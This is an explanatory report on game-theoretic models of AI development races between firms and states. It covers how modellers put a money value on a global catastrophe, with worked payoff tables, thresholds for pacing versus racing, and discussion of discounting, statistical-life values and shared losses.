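# Putting a money value on global catastrophe in models of AI races

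## What a race model contains and what it means to price a catastrophe

A race model is a mathematical game in which two or more firms or states, each wanting to be first, choose how fast or how safely to develop advanced AI. Economists and game theorists build such models to find out when competition leads developers to take risks that each would avoid if it had no rivals. These risks, called global catastrophic risks, range from disasters that humanity would survive to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

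Race models bear on a current dispute over slowing AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival firms voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a race model to examine whether profit-seeking firms would ever slow down without a government making them.

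A race model's results depend partly on the value the modeller assigns to the catastrophe. A lost market can be roughly priced, but human extinction has no obvious price and still needs a number, because payoffs in a game are numbers.

### A race between two countries

Take two countries. Each picks a careful pace or a fast one, without knowing what the other has picked, and the fast pace skimps on safety. One country gets there first and collects the prize, V, which is what a competitor gains by being first with AI that works as intended. The other gets nothing. At equal pace each has an even chance of winning, while a careful country facing a fast one wins only one time in five. If either goes fast, there is a catastrophe probability, p, of 10 per cent. A catastrophe costs each country the catastrophe loss, D, whichever of them caused it, which makes it a shared loss. With V and D both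 at 100, the expected payoffs are these (Country 1's comes first in each cell):

| | Country 2 careful | Country 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 careful** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| **Country 1 fast** | 70, 10 | 40, 40 |

In the top right cell, for instance, Country 1 gets a fifth of the prize (20) minus an expected loss of 10. The numbers are illustrative. The structure comes from a game that Abraham, Kavner and Moon built at RAND, a US research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Their version also gives the runner-up a payoff, since it can adopt the technology later, and combines p and D into a single shared cost.

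An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Both countries going fast is an equilibrium here, because a country that slowed down alone would drop from 40 to 10. Both going carefully is not, because either could switch to fast and move from 50 to 70. Going fast is therefore the better choice for each country whatever the other does, so they end up with 40 each when they could have had 50 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who are questioned separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but both would be better off if they both kept silent than if they both betrayed.

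If D rises from 100 to 500 and everything else stays the same, the expected loss rises from 10 to 50. A country that goes fast against a careful rival then gets 30, less than the 50 it gets by staying careful, so mutual care becomes an equilibrium. Mutual speed remains an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0 each, because a country that slowed down alone would get −30. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one of which is better for both countries. The difficulty is reaching that outcome together, because a country that expects its rival to go fast will still go fast. This is why Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification, meaning ways for each side to show that it is keeping to the slower pace.

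A country stops gaining from going fast alone when the expected loss, p × D, equals the extra winnings. These are (0.5 − x) × V, where x is a careful country's chance of beating a fast one. If x is 0.2, V is 100 and p is 0.1, the extra winnings are 30 and the threshold for D is 300, three times the prize.

The bad equilibrium depends on the assumption that a single fast country brings the full 10 per cent risk, so once the rival has gone fast, slowing down does not reduce the risk. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that further work might change. Suppose that two fast countries together doubled the risk to 20 per cent, with D still at 500. Going fast against a fast rival would then yield −50, worse than the −30 from staying careful, and the bad equilibrium would disappear.

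### Four things the cost can be

A modeller could leave D out and simply let catastrophe wipe out the prize. Fudenberg and Koh, for example, assume that disaster ends both firms' profits for good, and they subtract nothing further. Catastrophe then has a payoff of zero. In the two-country game, going fast against a careful rival would yield 90 per cent of 80, or 72, against 50 for staying careful. A bigger prize wouldn't change the choice, because every payoff would grow in proportion. The choice would depend only on p, which would have to exceed 37.5 per cent before mutual care became stable.

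In a winner-takes-all race with no separate term for catastrophe, a competitor that is sure to lose already expects zero, so extinction would leave it no worse off and any gamble with a chance of winning looks worth taking. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give much the same reason for including such a term in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They argue that without one, losing control of a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in nearly all economically relevant work) could be no worse than living under a rival's technological supremacy. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and measure the cost of lost control against it, so a cost of 5 means a loss five times the gain from winning.

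In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) has to treat D as a sum of money because his equation for the winner's payoff subtracts it alongside the developer's investment. He describes D as "monetized disutility", meaning a loss of welfare converted into money. To make the conversion, an economist estimates how much wellbeing the catastrophe destroys, then how much money people would trade for that much wellbeing. An extra dollar usually adds less to a rich person's wellbeing than to a poor person's, so the same loss of wellbeing converts to a larger sum in a richer society.

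This conversion is not needed to predict what the two countries will do. Multiplying both V and D by a trillion, or restating them in yen, leaves every comparison in the table unchanged. The countries' choices depend on whether D ÷ V exceeds (0.5 − x) ÷ p, which is 3 in the example.

A finance ministry needs D in dollars. A research programme that would cut p from 10 to 9 per cent is worth up to 1 per cent of D to each country, but its budget is set in dollars. Taxes and liability rules also need dollar amounts, as does Tan's proposal that developers post collateral before they deploy a system. A dollar figure for V would put D in dollars too, but any uncertainty in V would carry over to D. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates of AI's worldwide economic value of up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year. That isn't the same as one competitor's prize, but if V had that range and D were three times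 V, the range for D would be about $25 trillion wide.

### From welfare to money

Economists have written little about extinction until recently. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, asked why in a lecture at the University of Tasmania in May 2026, which appears as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). His explanation is that the discipline's tools suit small changes, risks that have a price and outcomes within a familiar range. Recessions, floods and even wars fit well enough, because output falls and later recovers. To show why extinction does not, he writes society's welfare as

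W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

where the integral runs from today onward, c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) the wellbeing it brings, ρ the discount rate, and E an average over possible futures. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession lowers c for some years. Extinction sets S to zero, and everything after that date drops out of the sum.

Estimating the probabilities is a further obstacle. House fires happen often enough for insurers to know that the annual chance is about 1 in 300, but there is no such record for human extinction. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for cases where nobody can put a well-founded number on the odds.

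Leigh would still keep cost-benefit analysis, because giving it up would mean losing "a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss". This is a reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't settle which figure to use. The argument is most persuasive when a safety measure is cheap and every plausible loss is enormous, because a tenfold error in D then doesn't change the conclusion. A race model can be more sensitive to such an error. In the two-country game, the turning point lies between a D of 100 and a D of 1,000, so a tenfold error can change the result.

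The conversion to money usually starts from willingness to pay, the most a person or society would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. In an example from *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. A group of 100,000 such people would pay $10 million in total and could expect one fewer death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which also equals the average payment divided by the cut in each person's risk ($100 ÷ 0.00001).

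The EPA stresses that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. It has proposed the name "value of mortality risk reduction" instead, because the current one makes people think of having to choose between their money and their life. The agency's default VSL is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which it applies to rules that typically change a person's risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe when a racing state wins, so any estimate that scales VSL up to the whole of humanity has to extend it from small risks to much larger ones.

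The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of later costs and benefits. At 5 per cent, $105 next year counts as $100 today. Leigh gives 3 to 5 per cent as the range common in economics and finds it sensible for streams of income, but not for lives. Over 500 years, 5 per cent a year compounds to a factor of about 39 billion, so one person alive now would outweigh 8 billion people living five centuries from now, just as Christopher Columbus would outweigh everybody alive today.

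### Who bears the loss

Discounting determines how much weight losses in later years receive. Modellers must separately choose whose losses to count in D, and the broadest choice includes people who do not yet exist. On what philosophers call the total view, extinction destroys the value of all the worthwhile lives that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, it harms only those already alive, since nobody is worse off for never having been born. Leigh leans towards counting future lives and observes that the unborn cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Their interests are considered in a decision only if someone now living chooses to include them.

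Even if we count only people alive today, there are about 8 billion, and most of them are not players in the game. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts the gains and losses of everyone in the model, may still leave them out. Tan's planner adds up the two players' losses and gets 2D. Adding up the payoffs in the table above gives a total of 100 if both countries are careful and 80 if either goes fast. Somebody wins the prize in every cell, so speed only changes who gets it, and a planner would never choose speed at any positive D. That result is partly an artefact of the table, which assigns no value to having useful AI sooner.

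A self-interested state counts only its own survival, prosperity and standing, and a firm may count even less. Leigh complains that firms and states capture much of the gain from frontier technologies but bear only a fraction of the harm, and some models deliberately include this imbalance. In the two-company game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each unsafe choice raises a company's own risk of a setback, but only the winner faces that risk, and the loser keeps what it has earned along the way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster can strike both firms, but each firm counts only its own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also gave some weight to the harm to society.

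## The view that catastrophe only ends the racers' own gains

In race models that leave out D, a competitor loses only what it stood to gain if a catastrophe happens, which is the prize in some models and future profits in others.

### Choosing how much safety to give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability p = 1 − s.

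A team gets 1 from a safe win and 0 from a disaster, whichever team caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 gets nothing from a rival's success, the same as it gets from a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them have settled on the same s. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at a cost of ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

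s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether.

This calculation counts as a cost only the wins that a team spoils for itself. At full enmity, a losing team gets 0 whether or not the winner's AI works, so extinction is no worse for it than losing. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's triumph.) If D were put back in, so that a disaster also cost every team D in units of the prize, the safety level would be 1 + D times as high, up to the maximum of 1. A D no larger than the prize would be enough to make the two fully hostile teams choose complete safety.

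Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace the finding that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge to two strong assumptions, that the smallest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner's AI can cause harm. They find that public knowledge is often safer when luck plays a larger part in deciding the winner.

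### A setback for the risk-taker alone

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it leaves every team with 0. Han and colleagues' race lasts W rounds on average. In each round a team either pays for safety precautions or skips them, and a team that skips them develops k times as fast. Both teams earn a small income along the way, and the first to finish takes the prize V, which they split equally if they tie. If a team wins after skipping precautions throughout, there is a probability p that it loses everything it has accumulated. A careful rival keeps its own small income. *Humans Are More Diverse* has a similar rule.

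Han and colleagues defend this choice by contrasting AI races with climate change, which endangers all parties together. They think the risk from an AI race falls more on individual developers or users. That is reasonable for a failed product or a ruined reputation, but not for extinction, which would also kill a careful rival.

Teams in this model copy whichever strategy has been doing better, as in models of biological evolution, rather than calculating an equilibrium. When the prize is large, the small incomes hardly matter, and a careful team earns V/2W per round against another careful team and almost nothing against a reckless one. A reckless team expects (1 − p) × kV/W against a careful team and half of that against another reckless one. Care spreads only if its two payoffs add up to more than those of recklessness, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3k). But the group does better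 with everyone careful than with everyone reckless once p is above 1 − 1/k. If reckless teams are twice as fast, these thresholds are 83 and 50 per cent. At any risk between them, recklessness spreads even though all the teams would do better if they were all careful.

If no team can lose more than its own gains, making all teams share the setback would barely change the thresholds. A careful team facing a reckless one does not win the prize, so a disaster could take only its small income.

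Han and colleagues also tested retaliation in kind, a strategy that starts carefully and then copies the rival's last move, but it made no difference to safety either. Sanctions worked better. When the prize was large, careful teams could restore safety throughout the middle range by bringing a reckless rival to a standstill, even if they lost just as much speed themselves.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

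Firms can change pace as they watch each other, but neither of these models fully allows for this. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose a development speed at every moment, where 1 is racing and 0 is pausing. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1 that neither firm can affect.

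The danger depends on how far the frontier is ahead of the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh call this distance D, but this report calls it z because it is not a loss. There is no risk unless z is positive. When it is, disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ (the chance per unit of time, given that none has happened yet), which may jump as the frontier crosses the threshold and can then rise with z. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

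A disaster affects the payoffs only by permanently ending both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, with α larger than β. Each firm's profits grow at α − β a year if both race, and at g(α − β) if both advance at speed g. Development costs nothing, and firms discount future profits at rate r, which exceeds α − β.

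Consider two firms that start level, exactly at the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year. If they both pace, meaning that they move along the threshold at speed g, there is never any risk. The present value of each firm's profits is

P = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

If they both race, profits grow faster but disaster may end them. A constant hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so

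R = 1 ÷ (r + λ − (α − β))

Fudenberg and Koh allow the hazard to rise during the race. They therefore define the effective hazard as the constant λ that would give the same racing payoff. Pacing pays at least as well as racing when P is at least as large as R, which means that r + λ − (α − β) must be at least r − g(α − β). The discount rate cancels, although it still affects the effective hazard when risk rises over time. What remains is

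effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, with time in years, profits grow by 10 per cent a year under racing and 5 per cent under pacing, so the hazard has to reach 5 per cent a year before the firms prefer to pace. At 4 per cent they would rather race, although a constant hazard of 4 per cent a year means a 33 per cent chance of disaster within a decade. The level of profits does not affect the choice, just as the size of the prize did not affect it in the two-country game without D.

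Even if firms prefer to pace together, doing so may not be an equilibrium, since each firm might gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on the current state of the race, and they find three cases. To illustrate these cases, let α be 0.2 and β be 0.1, which keeps the difference at 0.1.

- Below an effective hazard of 5 per cent, (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is not. A firm that breaks away to race sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same danger as if both were racing. Its profits are at least as high, because its rival is no further advanced. It can therefore secure at least R whatever its rival does.
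- From 5 to 10 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Inside this range both firms are better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.
- Above 10 per cent, which is (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. Against a rival that always races, a leader at the threshold gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth when it slows down for a while. Avoiding the hazard is now worth more than that.

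In the pacing equilibrium, a leader near the threshold waits for its rival to catch up, and the two then advance together. A leader far above the threshold keeps racing, because waiting for safety would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed in the meantime. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and a lower discount rate all make pacing easier to sustain. But faster safety progress can't remove the bad equilibrium by itself. When the hazard rises in proportion to z, racing is still an equilibrium at some levels of risk, even with g very close to 1.

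Firms may also react to the whole history of the race, so that one departure from pacing sets off a race that never ends. This threat supports permanent pacing exactly when P is at least R, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. The threat does not lower the 5 per cent threshold.

The threat is weaker if a firm can build a lead in secret. In an extension of the model, a firm deploys new capabilities only after a lag L, and until then they bring neither profit nor risk and the rival can't see them. A firm that starts racing in secret can build a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival responds. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. Pacing fails at every lag if the hazard is below the lower threshold, and survives any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper one. Between the two thresholds, pacing survives only up to some maximum lag. With the figures above, a constant hazard of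 7 per cent and a discount rate of 12 per cent, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum of about six and a half years. At a hazard of 5.5 per cent, the maximum falls to about a year and a half.

Fudenberg and Koh draw a different lesson about information than Armstrong and colleagues do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot respond to what they later see, so knowing that a rival is close only adds pressure. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that breaks away, but only after they find out. That is the argument for embedded evaluators, outside specialists who follow a company's unreleased work. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as an example.

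### Waiting for the other firm to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, treats stopping as permanent. It again models two firms whose payoffs fall to zero after a disaster, which Fudenberg and Koh interpret as the extinction of the industry. The risk comes from advancing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped advancing. The firms keep earning from what they have built. An August 2026 revision explains that a firm might be unable to restart because it would have to rebuild its teams and infrastructure.

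If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither stops before the point that a monopolist would choose or goes beyond the point at which a firm would stop even if it expected its rival's technology to stay frozen. A firm that stops at this second point knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

Slow news can remove that limit. A firm that stops first loses ground while its rival carries on, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If the average delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When profits respond to technology as in the model above and the hazard is a constant λ greater than α, such equilibria exist if news arrives at a rate below

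rα ÷ (λ − α + β)

With r at 0.12, α at 0.2, β at 0.1 and a hazard of 25 per cent a year, the critical rate is 0.16 a year, which corresponds to an average delay of a little over six years. A higher hazard makes the firms tolerate longer delays, because it reduces the value of continuing to race more than it reduces the value of stopping first.

Faster monitoring leads to a war of attrition, in which both firms want the race to end, as several laboratory leaders have said of their own, but each would rather stop second and keep a small lead. Under some further conditions, if monitoring is fast enough, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium. The expected overshoot is then of the same order as the delay, so it shrinks towards zero as monitoring improves.

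Disaster becomes more likely if each firm suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. If the firms consider this likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust they may either stop immediately or race for ever, and at high levels two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever. Faster monitoring encourages a firm to stop first, since a rational rival will soon follow. But a firm also loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, a plan to stop together fails.

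In their final variation, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the systems already built remain dangerous after both firms stop. Stopping then no longer removes the risk, and raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology makes the firms race for longer. Because they have less future profit to protect, a little extra risk reduces their expected profits by less. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It follows from measuring the loss from catastrophe by expected profits, which are smallest for the firms in the greatest danger.

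### Dividing up the pressure to race

These models show when firms race, but not how much of the pressure to race comes from rivalry and how much from ignoring the harm to others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the stakes of all three. If none occurs, each laboratory keeps a basic business value and one of them also wins the prize. Arriving early makes winning more likely but not certain.

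Gan measures the pressure by a hurdle, which is how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory accepts it. If a common rule slowed all three laboratories together, the hurdle would be the monthly discount rate of 0.25 per cent, because none would fall behind and the only drawback would be waiting longer for the payoff. A laboratory deciding alone has a hurdle of about 8.3 per cent.

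| Source of the pressure | Calculation | Hazard per month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25% |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1) × r | 0.50% |
| Contest for the prize | κ × (N − 1) × π | 7.5% |

N is the number of laboratories. The hazard externality arises because a laboratory that waits a month alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by waiting together. In the contest term, κ (0.075) measures how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π (0.5) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

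The 7.5 per cent rests on an assumption, not a measurement. Gan assumes that racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research and chooses κ to produce that share, so the contest term accounts for whatever discounting and the externality do not explain. Other inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the race lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

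With these inputs, a common rule would lengthen the takeoff from 18 to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. Removing the contest alone would give 55 months and 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction in risk. But if the externality is removed first, removing the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the reduction, and the average of the two orders is 65 per cent. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the hurdle for a racing laboratory drops to 1.7 per cent and the contest's average share to 44 per cent. The claim that rivalry is the main cause therefore depends on assuming a high risk.

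A shared rule in this model serves only the laboratories' joint profits. It would slow them down so much, even with no deaths counted, that it seems to conflict with the 5 per cent threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms accept a large risk for the sake of growth. The results differ because waiting costs less in Gan's model, where the laboratories have no income during the takeoff and a joint delay costs them only 3 per cent a year in discounting. Fudenberg and Koh's firms give up profit growth for as long as they slow down. Little can be inferred from either result about the size of the catastrophe, because both papers cap the loss at the value of the business.

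Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each laboratory gains as much as before from speeding up. If the audits led every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the laboratories would respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent. If only one laboratory slowed to the pace set by the common rule, the others would slow only partly and the chance would be 57 per cent.

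### Profit as a measure of the loss

There is a good case for leaving D out of a model meant to predict what profit-seeking firms will do. If a company ignores harm to outsiders, subtracting that harm from its payoff overstates its incentive to slow down. Leaving D out also avoids a figure on which nobody agrees. Profit growth and discount rates are uncertain, but analysts already estimate both for other purposes, so the hazard is the main disputed number left. Results in favour of restraint are also more convincing without D. For example, Fudenberg and Koh's finding that two firms can sustain pacing does not depend on either firm caring about humanity.

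The main objection is that the cap on the loss does not depend on the harm. In the worked example, two firms prefer racing at a hazard of 4 per cent a year whether the disaster closes their industry or kills everyone on Earth, because they lose the same profits either way. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh cite earlier work on existential risk and on the value of life as precedents for setting payoffs to zero after a disaster. But the payoff in that work is people's wellbeing, so setting it to zero counts the loss of everything that makes life worth living, while setting profit to zero counts only the lost profit.

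Fudenberg and Koh reply that pacing would be easier to support if firms counted any of society's losses. This is right for their model, and the earlier figures suggest roughly how much firms would have to count. At a constant hazard of 1 per cent a year and a discount rate of 12 per cent, racing is worth 33 times a firm's current annual profit and pacing 14 times. The risk of a disaster at any future date has a present-value cost to the firm of 7.7 per cent of D, the loss it counts. The firm would therefore prefer joint pacing if D were about 250 times its annual profit. For a firm that earns $20 billion a year, that is roughly $5 trillion, or less than a twentieth of a year's world output, so counting even a small part of the harm from extinction would reverse its preference.

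A pure profit-maximiser counts none of it, so the reply shows the direction of the error but doesn't correct it. Some of the people who make these decisions probably also care about more than profit. Executives and their staff would die in an extinction along with their customers, and some of them presumably give that more weight than the lost earnings. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The assumption is harder to defend there, because a government whose population dies has lost far more than the income it expected from AI.

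## The view that a shared loss can outweigh the prize

Other models subtract such a loss, D, from every competitor's payoff and let D exceed the prize, V. Whether the competitors can hold back then depends largely on the ratio of D to V.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game

The two-country game described earlier gave the runner-up nothing. In the full RAND model, Abraham and colleagues give the winner a payoff of A and the runner-up B. The gain from being first, V, is therefore A − B. A careful country beats a fast one with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country goes fast, both bear a cost c, which stands for the expected loss, p × D.

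Country 1 can expect these payoffs:

- Both careful: 0.5A + 0.5B
- Country 1 alone goes fast: (1 − x)A + xB − c
- Country 1 alone stays careful: xA + (1 − x)B − c
- Both fast: 0.5A + 0.5B − c

A country that breaks away from mutual care gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, the second payoff minus the first. If c is smaller than (0.5 − x)(A − B), this gain is positive and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual care is stable and the game is a coordination game.

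Suppose that A is 15, B is 5 and x is 0.3. A − B is then 10, and the switch comes when c is 2:

| | Country 2 careful | Country 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 careful** | 10, 10 | 8 − c, 12 − c |
| **Country 1 fast** | 12 − c, 8 − c | 10 − c, 10 − c |

A country that breaks away gets 11 instead of 10 when c is 1, but only 9 when c is 3, so in the second case it would rather stay careful. Its preference switches when c is 2. If p is 10 per cent, that corresponds to a D of 20, twice the prize.

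Shrinking the prize has the same effect as enlarging the loss. If the runner-up got 10 instead of 5, the switch would happen at c = 1. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore make restraint stable even if nobody revised their estimate of the danger.

In the right-hand column, c appears in both of Country 1's payoffs and cancels, so going fast against a fast rival is better by 2 whatever the value of c. In Tan's model, the loss cancels out of the decision to deploy altogether. No loss is large enough to remove the racing equilibrium unless a second fast country adds to the risk. The equilibrium would also disappear if x were above one half, so that careful countries were more likely to win. Abraham and colleagues think this unlikely, but they note that minor accidents could turn the public against fast development and slow it down.

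The model also has many rounds, because countries revise their plans as AI improves. In each round there is a probability q that artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks) does not arrive, in which case the countries earn interim returns from their progress so far. If q is 0.9, they can expect nine such rounds before it arrives.

Suppose each country sticks to one strategy throughout. If breaking away earns a country 0.5 more per round than mutual care does, nine rounds add 4.5 to the gain from breaking away, and mutual care is stable only if c exceeds 6.5 instead of 2. If mutual care earns 0.5 more per round, it is stable even when c is zero. Interim returns can therefore matter more than the catastrophe, especially when the breakthrough is far off.

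If countries can react to each other, each can threaten to go fast for ever after a single breach. A country that breaks away then gets its extra return for at most one round. This lowers the required c from 6.5 to 0.65, assuming that interim returns are the same whether all countries go fast or all take care.

Repetition doesn't help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of striking first all make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear once Root adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

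### Four combinations of racing and pausing

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a large enough loss can end the race even if the rivals don't trust each other. Two states each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing temporarily to maximise safety. A safe win is worth 1, so the loss from a catastrophe, D, is a multiple of that prize. Roussel and colleagues let D exceed 1 because extinction or the collapse of civilisation would be worldwide and irreversible, and could far outweigh any strategic gain.

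The winner's choice determines the risk of catastrophe, which is zero if the winner paused and 15 per cent if it raced. Racing also improves the odds of winning. Suppose that a rival's safe win is worth nothing and that technological uncertainty, which loosens the link between capability and victory, is at the lower of the two levels that Roussel and colleagues plot. Two equally capable states then have even chances if they both race or both pause, but if only one races, it wins 82 per cent of the time.

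If both states pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that breaks away expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15D), which is less than 0.5 when D is above about 1.6, so mutual pausing is stable above that value. Against a rival that races, pausing gives 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15D and racing gives 0.425 − 0.15D. Pausing is better when D is above about 8.9, so mutual racing is then no longer an equilibrium.

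These thresholds change if one state is ahead. The last column below applies the formulas to a leader that wins 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice.

| World | Stable outcome | D, equal states | D, clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, follower races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
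| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In the RAND model, Trust is the coordination game. Subversion arises because a clear leader will probably win even if it pauses, while the follower has little chance unless it cuts corners. Mutual pausing becomes the only stable outcome at a much lower D when one racer clearly leads than when the racers are equal, which suggests that a close race is the hardest to stop.

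Safe Harmony has no counterpart in the RAND model, where one fast country creates the full risk whatever the other does. In the model that produces Safe Harmony, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18 per cent of the time, and those wins are safe. This is hard to reconcile with a pause that halts development. If a paused state could never beat a racing one, its pause would not reduce the risk, and racing would be the better reply to a racing rival at every value of D. The result therefore holds only if pausing means slowing down to develop AI safely, not stopping altogether.

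The thresholds are also sensitive to quantities that nobody can measure well. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2 for equal states. A loss five times the prize would then put the states in Safe Harmony instead of Trust. Reducing the winner's advantage also lowers the thresholds, to 0.8 and 5.9 if a state gets 0.3 from its rival's safe win instead of nothing.

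The evidence for the 15 per cent risk is weak. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of experts and report that the median forecast for human extinction is usually about 5 per cent. They also cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes on this scale, and a 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome from earlier surveys. The 15 per cent figure lies within this range, but they give no calculation for it. The surveys asked about advanced AI in general, while the model's figure should measure the extra risk that comes from racing instead of pausing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such surveys involve considerable uncertainty.

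For equal states, replacing 15 per cent with 5 per cent raises the lower threshold from 1.6 to 2.9, and replacing it with 31 per cent lowers the threshold to 0.5. The direction is as expected, but the size of the change also reflects the assumption that each precaution a state drops makes it faster, so a state that accepts more risk also gains more speed.

### The break-even risk

If restraint means that nobody builds the technology at all, the loss must be larger to justify it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, models this choice for two sides that could each build a superintelligence. If neither builds one, both get 0. If one side wins and keeps control of its AI, it gains V and the other side loses V, because the winner uses its AI to take from the loser. The winner loses control with probability p, and each side then loses D.

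A side that builds while its rival holds back expects (1 − p)V − pD. Setting this to zero gives the break-even risk:

p* = V ÷ (V + D)

At risks below the break-even level p*, building alone is worthwhile and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above p*, neither side wants to be the only one to build, and an agreement to hold back is stable. If the loss D equals the prize V, p* is 50 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent if the loss is 9 times the prize, and to 1 per cent if the loss is 99 times the prize.

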